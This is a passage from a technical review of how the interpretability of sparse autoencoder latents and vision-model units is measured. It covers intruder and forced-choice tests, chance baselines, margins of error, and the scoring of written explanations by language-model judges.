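A latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles. Whole passages are necessary because many latents activate on several tokens in a row, and this would not be visible in single words.

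The deciles divide only the passages that activate the latent, so even passages in the lowest decile activate it. This avoids a problem with the harder forced-choice tests, in which a query from the 95th percentile of all images may not activate a rarely active unit at all.

### People and language models

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents and found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the highest deciles. Accuracy was over 80% for a third of the latents and under 30% for one in seven. It was up to 20 points lower in the lowest deciles than in the highest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75% in every decile.

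Both raters helped design the task and know what SAE latents tend to look like, so they are not typical participants. Expertise made little difference in the image experiments, but nobody has checked this for text. The raters also saw 10 to 20 trials per latent and could have remembered earlier ones, although they mixed trials from different latents to make this harder.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test as the human raters, with many more trials per latent. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores across latents, the highest of any language model tested. Three other large models reached 0.77 to 0.83. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.64 and found only 27% of the intruders, so testing with a weak model makes nearly every latent look uninterpretable.

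Claude mostly scored lower than the human raters. Paulo and Belrose welcome this, because a model that outscored people might be using convoluted patterns that people can't see. The result is reassuring about the average latent, but the model could still be using such patterns for a few latents. Part of the gap may also exist because the raters could remember earlier trials, while the model started each one afresh.

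The final version of *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) extended the human test to 105 latents. The results hardly changed. Accuracy was 64% overall and 78% in the highest deciles, and the correlation with Claude was 0.83.

### A latent with two meanings can pass

One might expect a polysemantic unit to fail this test, but it often won't. Suppose that half of the examples in a decile show cats and half show cars, and that the intruder shows a loaf of bread. A careful test-taker groups the examples by subject and picks the one without a partner:

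| The four activating examples | How often this occurs | Examples without a partner | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cats or all cars | 1/8 | the bread | 100% |
| Two cats and two cars | 3/8 | the bread | 100% |
| Three of one and one of the other | 1/2 | the bread and the single cat or car | 50% |

The expected score is 75%. Only the last case causes trouble, and it is the "taxis" problem again.

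Drawing all four examples from one decile raises the score further. In the imaginary cat-and-car unit from earlier, cats activate the unit more strongly than cars do. Of the 1,000 images, the top decile contains about 99 cats and one car, and the bottom decile has the reverse. The two subjects mix evenly only in the middle. Averaged over all ten deciles, the expected score is about 85%, which would put this unit in the top third of the latents that Paulo and Belrose tested. A high score therefore shows that inputs that activate a unit to a similar degree tend to have something in common, but it doesn't show whether inputs that activate it to different degrees do.

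### An intruder that also activates the latent

Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing where the intruder comes from. In this variant, all five passages activate the latent, but four come from one decile and the intruder comes from another, so the test-taker has to notice a difference in how strongly the passages activate it.

If a latent is a simple on-off detector for one thing, examples that activate it strongly and weakly should look alike, and accuracy should be close to 20% for every pair of deciles. If it instead measures the degree of something, such as how angry a text is, accuracy should rise with the distance between the deciles. Accuracy should also be about the same whether the intruder comes from the higher or the lower decile, because one furious text among four mildly annoyed ones is as easy to spot as the reverse.

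Llama 3.1 70B was tested this way on 3,700 latents. Its accuracy was highest, at 51%, when four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest. With four weakly activating passages and a strongly activating intruder, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. When the majority came from a low decile, accuracy was essentially never above chance, whatever decile the intruder came from.

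Paulo and Belrose do not explain the asymmetry, but a likely reason is that strongly activating passages resemble each other while weakly activating ones vary more. Take a latent for units of measurement. If four strongly activating passages mention 2,000 kg of steel, 10 tons of wheat, 60 mg and 40 tons, a weakly activating passage about "chapter 12" would stand out. Now suppose the four are weakly activating passages containing "chapter 12", "a handful of sand", "twice as heavy" and "ten days since", and the intruder is the passage about steel. The intruder is then the clearest example of what all five have in common, so a sensible test-taker would pick one of the others, which would explain why accuracy falls below chance.

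They conclude that most latents can't be both on-off detectors and monosemantic (responding to a single thing). The asymmetry is also evidence against the idea that most latents measure a degree. The first conclusion is plausible, but the average accuracy does not quite prove it. Llama could also average 51% by finding every intruder for 39% of the latents and guessing on the other 61%, and those 61% might still be monosemantic on-off detectors. Such a clean split is unlikely, and scores for individual latents would show whether it occurred.

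### Embeddings instead of a language model

The intruder test needs a capable language model, and running one on many thousands of latents takes a lot of compute. Paulo and Belrose therefore tried example embedding scoring, which needs less compute and makes nearly the same comparison as the MIS, but with texts. A small embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and the score is an AUC instead of an average probability.

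These scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. This is probably mainly because the embedding model summarizes the whole passage, while a latent may respond to a single token in it. Two passages about steel production get similar vectors even if only one mentions a weight. The highlighting is meant to help with this, but an ordinary embedding model has not learned what the markers mean.

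For the final version, Paulo and Belrose trained a larger embedding model on passages with highlighted tokens. The training passages came from about 300 latents of a different network, so the model couldn't memorize the latents in the test. The correlation with human scores rose to 0.78, compared with 0.42 for an embedding model without this training and 0.75 for a language model taking the intruder test. The conclusion still includes the claim that the embedding method agrees less with people, but the new results no longer support it.

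### Random intruders and near misses

The second step of the procedure hardly restricts the choice of intruder. These SAEs activate 32 latents on every token, so every passage activates some other latent. The intruder is therefore much like a random passage and usually differs from the others in subject, style and vocabulary.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), which helped to inspire the task, illustrates word intrusion with "one, two, three, elephant". The intruder is easy to find, even for someone who mistakenly thinks the unit responds to short words. If the intruder were "ten", the test-taker would need a much more precise idea, perhaps that the unit responds only to the first few numbers.

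With passages, an intruder can be close to the others in several ways. Suppose again that the latent responds to measurements, and that the four activating passages are about tons of steel and wheat:

| Intruder | Mistaken ideas about the latent that still give the right answer |
|---|---|
| A dog walks in the park | heavy industry, trade, numbers, the word "tons" |
| The 2,000 workers of a steel mill | the word "tons" |
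| Friends have tons of fun | heavy industry, trade, numbers |

The second and third intruders are near misses, and each exposes mistakes that the other doesn't. The third is especially useful for language models, because many latents respond to a word only in a certain context. A random intruder rarely contains the word, so it can't show whether the test-taker has noticed the context.

Intruders that resemble the other examples make the test harder for programs as well. *Creation and Evaluation of Datasets for Distributional Semantics Tasks* (2019) tests word embeddings on intruders at four levels of difficulty among terms from fantasy novels. The best accuracy was 76% when the intruder was very similar in meaning to the other terms, and 92% when it was two levels easier. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) uses separate tasks for easy and hard cases. Its word intrusion task tests whether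 a topic is coherent, using intruders that are clearly different in meaning. A second task mixes words from the two topics that are easiest to confuse, to test whether a topic is distinct from its nearest neighbour.

Researchers who test written explanations of latents already use near misses. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read an explanation and chose between a text that strongly activates the latent and a similar text that does not activate it. *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation of a software library for scoring latents, describes an option to search automatically for such similar texts, which it calls "hard negatives".

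This kind of search also finds the latent's own mistakes. Suppose a latent responds to 95% of all measurements and misses the rest for no clear reason. A random intruder will almost never be one of the missed measurements, but a program that looks for the most similar passages with zero activation will pick them out, and then even someone who understands the latent perfectly has to guess. A low score with near misses can therefore mean either that people have too broad an idea of the latent or that the latent is unreliable. Reading the intruders that fooled people would usually show which.

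### Intruders among proteins

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the intruder task on Boltz-1, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and whose inputs most people can't read. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain is called a residue. Each example in the task is a stretch of 33 residues, with the residues that activate the latent highlighted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and was also given the protein's name and notes on what nearby residues do.

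Jedryszek and Crook counted a latent as passing if accuracy on it was at least 50%. Of 141 latents from one layer, 17 passed. Average accuracy over all 5,640 trials was 34%.

Claude, the judge, was responding mostly to the type of amino acid highlighted. A rule that compares only which amino acids are highlighted was right 36% of the time, slightly more often than Claude. Sixteen of the 17 latents that passed with Claude also passed with this rule. In 150 trials, the intruder happened to have the same most common highlighted amino acid as the other windows. Claude's accuracy in these trials was 15%, no better than guessing, compared with 35% in the other trials for the same latents. The instructions probably contributed to this, since they told Claude to consider the type of amino acid first.

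The latents themselves were often more specific. Jedryszek and Crook took descriptions of the latents from a separate language model call and compared them with databases of known protein features. The context in the description was correct for 11 of the 16 latents they could check. One latent responds to the amino acid histidine, but only in rare contexts. It activated on nine of the 23 places in the data where histidine is followed by arginine and aspartate, a sequence found in enzymes called kinases. The histidines it activated on were 114 times as likely as histidines in general to be in this sequence. This latent passed the intruder test, but a judge could have found the intruder by looking for the window without a highlighted histidine. Testing whether the latent distinguishes between contexts would require matched intruders with histidine in other contexts, which Jedryszek and Crook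 recommend.

The highlights could also give away the intruder. Each activating window was centred on the residue with the strongest activation, but if the intruder's highlights were placed at random, its central residue would usually be unmarked. A program given only the positions of the highlights could then find the intruder 80% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook instead copied the highlight pattern from another of the latent's own windows, which reduced the program's accuracy to 20%, the same as chance.

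Paulo and Belrose also place the intruder's highlights at random, and they report no such check. Their passages could reveal the intruder in a similar way, because the latents often activate on several adjacent tokens and random highlights are rarely adjacent.

The protein study initially had an even more basic fault. The judge could write only 16 tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning before it gave a number, and every latent scored near chance. Jedryszek and Crook became suspicious and tested 20 latents known to respond to particular amino acids. These scored 17% with the 16-token limit and 97% with a 512-token limit. Without these controls, they could not have told a broken test from a network full of uninterpretable latents.

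### Odd-one-out tasks and diversity

In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose an odd-one-out task for images that doesn't require a language model. A similarity model such as DreamSim or LPIPS replaces the human participant, and the score measures how consistent a unit's most activating inputs look. They expect the method to work for text and biological data too. Untrained text embeddings did poorly in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, which suggests that the method will need a carefully chosen similarity model for each kind of data.

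Their second task, cross-odd-one-out, measures how diverse a set of units is, which a score for single units can't do. If an SAE had a thousand latents that all responded to dogs, each could get a perfect score, and so would the SAE as a whole, even though its latents represented only one concept.

Issa and colleagues have so far published only a conference abstract, without a formula or results. The simplest version of the idea would take four exemplars from one unit and the intruder from another. If the two units respond to different things, the intruder stands out. If both respond to dogs, the test-taker sees five dogs and has to guess. Suppose that the units cover $m$ clear concepts equally often. Two randomly chosen units then share a concept with a probability of about $1/m$, and the expected accuracy is

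$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) \cdot 1 + \frac{1}{m} \cdot 0.2 = 1 - \frac{0.8}{m}.$$

This gives 20% for one concept, 60% for two, 92% for ten and 99.2% for a hundred. The measure would easily detect the SAE with a thousand dog latents, but it would barely distinguish a set of units with a hundred concepts from one with a thousand. Choosing the second unit from the first one's closest neighbours would make the measure more sensitive, for the same reason that near misses make the ordinary task more sensitive.

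## Chance levels, shortcuts and measurement error

A score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing what people would score if they didn't understand the unit. Blind guessing gives 50% in a forced-choice task and 20% in an intruder task with five examples. But people rarely guess blindly, and hints in the pictures can raise their accuracy well above those levels even when they don't understand the unit. The score of a single unit also has a wide margin of error, because researchers usually collect only a few dozen answers per unit.

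### Right answers without understanding

A participant can answer correctly by elimination, rejecting the query that resembles the weak references, without knowing what activates the unit. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the weak references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. That is enough to pick the right query, although it is hard to describe what the strong references have in common.

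Matching by overall subject is another shortcut. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds to fish scales. The images that activate it most will show fish and those that activate it least may show dogs, so a participant can answer correctly by matching fish with fish, without noticing the scales. Colour can also be a shortcut, because if the fish are all under water, the bluer query is probably correct. But for a unit that responds to blue, a participant who matches by colour has understood the unit, so the answers alone don't show whether a participant took a shortcut.

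The 2024 study tried to block the subject shortcut. For each unit, the researchers looked up the ImageNet labels of the strong references and searched the 400 weakest images for nine with the same labels. When they found too few, they used broader labels from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, such as "dog" instead of a particular breed. This worked for all but one of the 80 units.

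With the matched references, accuracy on ResNet-50's neurons was 76.2%, compared with 78.8% in a separate experiment without matching. For directions computed from the same layers, accuracy was 85.1% with matching and 83.5% without. Blocking the shortcut therefore lowered accuracy by three points at most. But Colin and colleagues reviewed the trials afterwards and judged that the matching had only partly worked, because weak references with the right labels can still share a colour or a background.

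### How far elimination alone gets people

In 2026, Colin and colleagues measured elimination more directly on two of the networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strong references with images from the middle of the ranking, around rank 25,000 of 50,000. These images are close to an arbitrary selection and reveal little or nothing about what activates the unit. If people could succeed only by understanding the unit, they would have scored 50%.

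| Network | Participants | Answers | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

Elimination is the most likely explanation, since the weak references were the only informative ones left. The queries alone probably provided little information, because people without any references had performed close to chance in the original experiment by Borowski and colleagues. The control may understate how well elimination works, because participants didn't know that the mid-ranked images were useless. Some may have seen a pattern in them that wasn't there and chosen the wrong query as a result.

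The intervals are too narrow, however, for a claim about the networks as a whole. They treat every answer as independent, although many answers concern the same unit and elimination surely works better for some units than for others. Suppose that the control covered 80 units per network and that accuracy varies between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, the value from the pilot study for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The standard error for ResNet-50 is then

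$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{80} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40 - 0.15^2}{2480}} \approx 0.019,$$

about twice as large as before. The intervals widen to roughly 56–64% for ResNet-50 and 50–58% for ViT-B/32, so elimination may hardly work at all on the second network.

### Do the baselines reverse a ranking?

In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues argue that this ranking reverses when each score is compared with the network's baseline. By subtraction, ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 (they give 27).

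One problem with subtraction is that a high baseline leaves less room for improvement. In the pilot by Fel and colleagues, where people without references were right 83% of the time, even perfect understanding could have added only 17 points. The usual remedy is to divide by the room that the baseline $b$ leaves:

$$k = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}.$$

This gives 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, practically a tie.

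Which correction is right depends on whether elimination and understanding work on the same trials. Suppose that people either solve a trial or guess. A score of $p$ then means that they solve a share $2p - 1$ of the trials, which is 66% for ResNet-50 and 60% for ViT-B/32. By the same rule, the control means that elimination alone solves 20% and 7%. The share of trials on which people understand the unit follows from how much the two overlap:

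| Assumption | Equivalent correction | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination works only where understanding fails | subtract the baseline (and double the result) | 46% | 53% |
| The two are independent | divide by the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Elimination works only where understanding works too | compare with 50%, as before | 66% | 60% |

The reversal appears only near the first row. That row is hard to believe, because if a unit's strongest and weakest images form two clear groups, the unit should be easy to understand and its task should be easy to solve by elimination.

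The 2024 experiment also gives some evidence. Removing elimination should have lowered ResNet-50's score by ten points if elimination helped only where understanding failed, or by about five if the two were independent. The observed drop was 2.6 points. The matching was incomplete, so the true drop is probably larger, but this result fits the lower rows better than the first row.

Even after subtracting the baselines, the evidence for a reversal is weak. ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points, with a margin of error of 4.1 points if both 2023 scores have a margin of two points. The 4.1-point margin ignores variation between units, and the baselines come from different participants than the scores. When Colin and colleagues repeated the forced-choice task on ResNet-50 in 2024 with nearly the same units, people scored 78.8% instead of 83%, a change larger than ViT-B/32's lead. The control shows that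 50% is the wrong baseline for at least one network, but not which of the two networks is easier to understand.

### The score of a network that has learned nothing

Another baseline is to change the network instead of the references. Zimmermann and colleagues tested an untrained ResNet-50 and found that its MIS was above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

The arithmetic of a convolutional filter makes this unsurprising. Take a filter in the first layer with random weights $w_{cij}$, where $c$ is the colour channel (red, green or blue) and $i, j$ is the position within the filter. Before any nonlinear step, and ignoring the edges of the picture, its average over the whole image is

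$$\sum_{c} \Big(\sum_{i,j} w_{cij}\Big)\, \bar{x}_c,$$

where $\bar{x}_c$ is the image's average amount of colour $c$. All the spatial detail cancels out, and the unit ranks photographs by a random mixture of red, green and blue. One end of the ranking might be full of sunsets and the other full of snow. Deeper units are more complicated, but they inherit some of this sensitivity to colour.

If a unit responds to colour, a person or a program can identify its exemplars by matching sunsets with sunsets. The high score is correct about the unit, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. During the first pass through the training data, the average machine interpretability score (MIS) rose to about 0.93, mostly because of the later layers, while the early layers didn't improve at all. A good score in the early layers may therefore be due as much to the properties of photographs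 and to averaging as to training.

Researchers have found similar results in language models, where a program scores written explanations of SAE latents. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from transformers with random weights can score surprisingly close to those from trained ones, and suggests that a random network may simply preserve structure already present in the text. *SAEBench* (2025) found that SAEs from the trained version of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, scored only slightly higher on explanations than SAEs from a random version. They were clearly better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to predict a property of a text.

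An untrained copy of the network is an easy control to run for image models, since the MIS needs no human answers. Subtracting its score from the trained network's would be a mistake if the aim is to count the units people can understand, because a unit that responds to colour is easy to understand whether or not training produced it.

### Clicking where the feature appears

Colin and colleagues blame the forced choice for the elimination problem and propose a task with no wrong query to eliminate. The task measures what they call localizability. The participant sees a feature visualization of an SAE latent, nine exemplars, and heatmaps that mark where in each exemplar the latent activates. The participant then clicks on the place in a new photograph where they expect the latent to activate.

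The researchers score the click against a heatmap of the new photograph. They make the heatmaps with RISE, a program that hides random parts of an image many times and records how the activation changes. Let $v$ be the heatmap's value at the click and $p$ the fraction of pixels with a value no higher than $v$. Let $p_\mu$ be the same fraction for the heatmap's mean value. The score simplifies to

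$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A click on the strongest pixel scores 1, a click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the weakest scores close to 0.

Suppose a latent responds to stripes and the new photograph shows a street with a striped awning. The heatmap is high on the awning and low everywhere else, with 70% of the pixels below the mean, so $p_\mu = 0.7$. A participant who clicks near the edge of the awning, on a pixel at the 94th percentile, scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.9$. One who clicks on the pavement, at the 35th percentile, scores $0.5 \times 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.25$.

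Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level for every latent and every model. But consider someone who clicks at random, with every pixel equally likely. Their $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Clicks below the mean score 0.25 on average and those above it score 0.75, so the expected score is

$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu.$$

This equals 0.5 only if the mean is also the median. It is 0.40 for the awning and 0.30 for a latent that activates in a tiny spot, with $p_\mu = 0.9$. The discrepancy arises because the values at random clicks average out to the mean, but the score depends on the pixel's rank. Colin and colleagues report medians for each model, and the median score of random clicks on the awning picture would be even lower, at 0.36.

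Random clicking scores lower on latents with small, concentrated activations than on diffuse ones, so equal scores on the two kinds of latent are different distances above chance. This bias works against models with more concentrated activations, so it can't explain why they scored higher in the study.

People who don't understand a latent will probably click on the main object rather than uniformly across the photograph. This may score well, because Colin and colleagues chose the three latents that mattered most for the model's prediction about each photograph, and what matters for recognizing a turtle is usually somewhere on the turtle. Participants in the click task can't answer by elimination, but they can still do well by clicking where photographs tend to have their main object. A control would be to show people the references for a different latent and measure how well their clicks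 score for the original one.

The heatmap is also only an estimate of where the latent activates. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from HSIC instead of RISE, all six models lost between 6 and 14 points. The two methods' model rankings correlated at 0.71, which is not significant with six models (p = 0.11), and one model fell from second place to fourth. A participant who clicked exactly on the peak of each HSIC heatmap would have earned a median of only 0.89 to 0.95 under RISE, depending on the model.

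### The margin of error for one unit

In the 2023 study, each unit's score is the share of correct answers among 30. If a unit scores 80%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073,$$

and the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. A unit with 24 correct answers out of 30 could easily have a true accuracy of 70% or 90%. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel accepted this when they planned the study. They chose 30 answers per unit so that the standard error would be about ten points at most.

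The true margin of error is probably wider than 14 points, because the 30 answers for a unit come from only ten sets of images, each shown to three people. If a set contains a misleading query, all three are likely to get it wrong. With a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same trial, 30 answers are equivalent to only $30 / (1 + 2\rho)$ independent ones. For $\rho = 0.3$, that is about 19 answers, and the margin grows to 18 points.

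Errors of this size matter most when someone picks out the best and worst units. If all 84 units of a network had a true accuracy of 80%, about one would have at least 29 of 30 correct answers by luck alone, and about one would have 18 or fewer. A researcher who reported these two units, at 97% and 60%, would seem to have found one that is easy to interpret and one that is hard to interpret. The remedy is to collect new answers for the selected units.

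Averages over a whole network are more precise, but their error depends mainly on how many units the researcher samples. In a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, Colin and colleagues drew random subsets and compared their average scores with the average of all 80. The typical difference was 2.9 points for 10 neurons, 1.4 for 30 and 0.6 for 60. The last figure understates the error for the whole network, because any 60 of the 80 neurons will have an average close to that of all 80. The results are consistent with a standard deviation between neurons of about ten points, which would give a standard error of about 1.3 points for an average over 60 neurons and 1.1 for all 80. Collecting more answers per neuron wouldn't reduce this part of the error.

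Rules for excluding participants can also shift a score. Fel and colleagues removed 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance. If everyone had been guessing, only about six people would have scored that low, so some of the 17 probably misunderstood the question and chose the wrong image on purpose. Removing them is reasonable, but the rule can only raise the average because it excludes low scorers and keeps people who scored unusually well by luck.

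### Comparing two-way and five-way tasks

Paulo and Belrose identified the intruder among five passages 65% of the time, while people chose the right one of two images for ResNet-50 83% of the time. Guessing would give 20% on the first task and 50% on the second. The simplest correction for this difference uses the same formula as before, with the guessing rate as the baseline. The intruder score becomes $(0.65 - 0.2)/0.8 = 0.56$ and the forced-choice score becomes $(0.83 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.66$, so the image score is still higher.

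This conversion treats every answer as either knowledge or a blind guess. In practice, people often have a vague idea that makes one option look a little better than the rest. A common model of this assumes that each option produces a noisy impression and that the person picks the strongest. If the correct option's impression is higher by $d$ standard deviations on average, the probability of a correct answer among $m$ options is

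$$P_m(d) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. To convert a score, one finds the $d$ that produces it in one task and computes the accuracy that the same $d$ would give in the other.

| | Know or guess | Noisy impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% in a five-way task, as a two-way score | 78% | 85% |
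| 80% in a two-way task, as a five-way score | 68% | 56% |

ResNet-50's 83% falls between the two conversions of the intruder score, so whether the images or the passages were easier depends on how people make their mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving the same people two-way and five-way versions of the same trials.

No conversion can remove the other differences between these tasks. The image study took its queries from the extremes of the ranking, while Paulo and Belrose drew passages from every activation decile. The conversions also depend on the true guessing rate. Before Jedryszek and Crook changed the highlights in the protein study, a guesser could have found the intruder 80% of the time from the highlights' positions alone, so a correction based on a 20% guessing rate would have been meaningless.

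Five options give a more precise estimate than two, because a lucky guess is less likely. Suppose people know the answer in 60% of trials and guess in the rest. With 30 answers, the 95% interval for that 60% extends 29 percentage points either way in a two-way task and 21 in a five-way task. The two-way task needs almost twice as many answers for the same precision, although reading five passages probably takes longer than comparing two pictures.

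## What exemplar scores say about written explanations

People who do well on an identification task have recognized something that a unit's exemplars share. Researchers often want a written description of it too, because a short text is easier to search and compare than a grid of pictures. But a unit's written explanation can be bad even when people can recognize what its exemplars share.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. One of its SAE latents responds most strongly to passages about food, such as leftovers. A language model wrote an explanation from these top exemplars, and a second model used it to tell activating from non-activating passages with 89% accuracy. When the first model instead saw exemplars from the whole activation range, it wrote a vague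 explanation about prepositions, possession and quantity, and accuracy fell to 54%. The latent was the same in both cases, so the low score was due to the explanation.

The reverse can also happen. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that activate it share no simple pattern, since they are places where such a word is likely to come next. Someone who studied them might learn very little, but an explanation of the latent's effect on the output could still be correct. To score such explanations, the researchers increase the latent's activation while the model generates text and measure whether the output makes the explanation easier to predict.

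### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

To test a written explanation, a researcher gives the test-taker the text instead of reference exemplars. Paulo and colleagues automated the whole procedure:

1. Run ten million tokens of text through the network and record where each latent activates.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. Ask it for a short explanation.
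3. Give a language model, the scorer, only this explanation and a set of passages to judge. In the main comparisons, 100 passages activate the latent, ten from each activation decile, and 100 don't.

Suppose the explanation is "positions in American football", and one passage is about a tight end who signed a new contract. The scorer can take three kinds of test:

| Test | What the scorer has to do | Cost per 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B |
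|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether the passage activates the latent | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it: "tight end" would be right, "contract" wrong | $676 |
| Simulation | Predict the activation of every token | $3,600 to $18,700 |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes OpenAI's simulation method and the pipeline from EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, as the two dominant systems in current practice.

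As a control, Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer random explanations. The median accuracy was 51% for both detection and fuzzing, compared with 74% and 76% for the real explanations in their standard setup. The scorer therefore uses the text, at least in this setup.

### How far the scores agree

Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores. Detection and simulation scores were less correlated, at 0.44. Fuzzing and simulation both depend on which tokens are active, while detection depends on which passages are active.

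This difference explains some large gaps between an explanation's scores. One explanation described verbs that link a subject to further information, such as "is". It scored 0.90 in fuzzing, because the scorer could recognize a marked "is". It scored 0.43 in detection, because most passages contain such a verb, so the explanation hardly helps to pick out the ones that activate the latent. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. The scorer recognized marked links but could not predict which parts of a link would be active.

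Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how well explanations matched the passages, using 81 latents and 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). A method that needs less computation, comparing embeddings of the explanation and the passages, scored 0.32.

Fuzzing can also have shortcuts that make the explanation unnecessary. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a stored fuzzing run on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents. Each of the 20 activating passages is 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token. In the five other passages, a sampling program chose which tokens to mark. A rule that answers "correct" whenever the ninth token is marked could do well without the explanation, much like the program that found intruders among proteins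 from the highlights alone. Always answering "correct" would be right 80% of the time. The paper also cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), who found that fuzzing was the least stable score when they varied the settings of such a pipeline.

### Explanations from the top or from the whole range

The food latent got a better explanation from its top exemplars, but many latents get a better one from exemplars across the whole activation range. One latent's strongest exemplars mention buffers, such as buffer zones between countries and chemical buffers in muscles. From these, the explainer wrote that the latent responds to the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects. Weaker exemplars include Civil War buffs, Buffy the vampire slayer and a buffet. An explanation based on the whole range added some of these, which raised fuzzing accuracy from 80% to 95% and detection accuracy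 from 74% to 93%.

An explanation can score 93% without being the best description of the latent. Even the better explanation here seems to miss a simpler pattern. It lists meanings and a few words, but most of the exemplars contain the letters "buff", including "rebuffs" and the name of the goalkeeper Buffon.

Over more than 500 latents, the average effect was small:

| Exemplars shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing accuracy | Median detection accuracy |
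|---|---|---|
| Top exemplars only | 73% | 72% |
| Random activating exemplars | 76% | 74% |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 77% | 74% |

Explanations written from top exemplars made it easier to reject passages that don't activate the latent, but accuracy dropped faster on weakly activating passages. Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring explanations only on top exemplars, as researchers had often done, would hide this drop.

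### Three texts that fit the same exemplars

In the most common human test of an explanation, raters look at a unit's top exemplars and say whether the text describes them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, object that this measures only recall. If $A$ is the set of inputs that activate the unit and $T$ is the set of inputs that fit the text, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|T|}.$$

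Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the written explanation, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit. Raters who see only activating inputs can't measure precision. They can measure recall only for the inputs that the researcher counted as activating, which are usually the ones that activate the unit most strongly.

Take a set of 10,000 images in which a unit activates on all 500 dogs and nothing else. Its top 50 images are all dalmatians, and there are no other dalmatians in the set. In total, 3,000 images show animals. "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" are all true of every top exemplar, so raters would give each a perfect score. Over the whole set, the three texts are very different:

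| Text | Top 50 that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation with the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 100% | 50/500 = 10% | 50/50 = 100% | 0.31 |
| Dog | 100% | 500/500 = 100% | 500/500 = 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 500/500 = 100% | 500/3,000 = 17% | 0.35 |

The last column treats the unit as simply on or off. Only "dog" does well on both recall and precision.

Some researchers test explanations in the opposite direction. In one of *SAEExplainer*'s tests, a language model reads the explanation and writes five texts that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The researchers then run all ten through the network and compare the activations. This is close to a test of precision. "Animal" would fail it, because pictures of cats and horses would not activate the dog unit. But "dalmatian" would pass this test as well as the earlier one, since every new picture of a dalmatian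 would activate the unit, even though the explanation misses 90% of what the unit responds to.

Paulo and colleagues argue that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes non-activating inputs. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating images, a scorer given the text "dalmatian" would be right 55% of the time, which exposes the problem because it is barely better than guessing. A scorer given "animal" would be right 87% of the time, because 7,000 of the 9,500 non-activating images show no animals.

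The test penalizes broad explanations even less when a unit rarely activates. Suppose a latent activates on 0.1% of passages, and an explanation fits those passages and nine times as many others, so its precision is 10%. The explanation fits only about one of 100 random non-activating passages, so detection accuracy is 99.5% despite the low precision. Paulo and colleagues recognize that random passages are a weak test of context, and suggest taking counterexamples from similar latents. Those counterexamples would reveal the low precision.

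### Two sanity checks for scores

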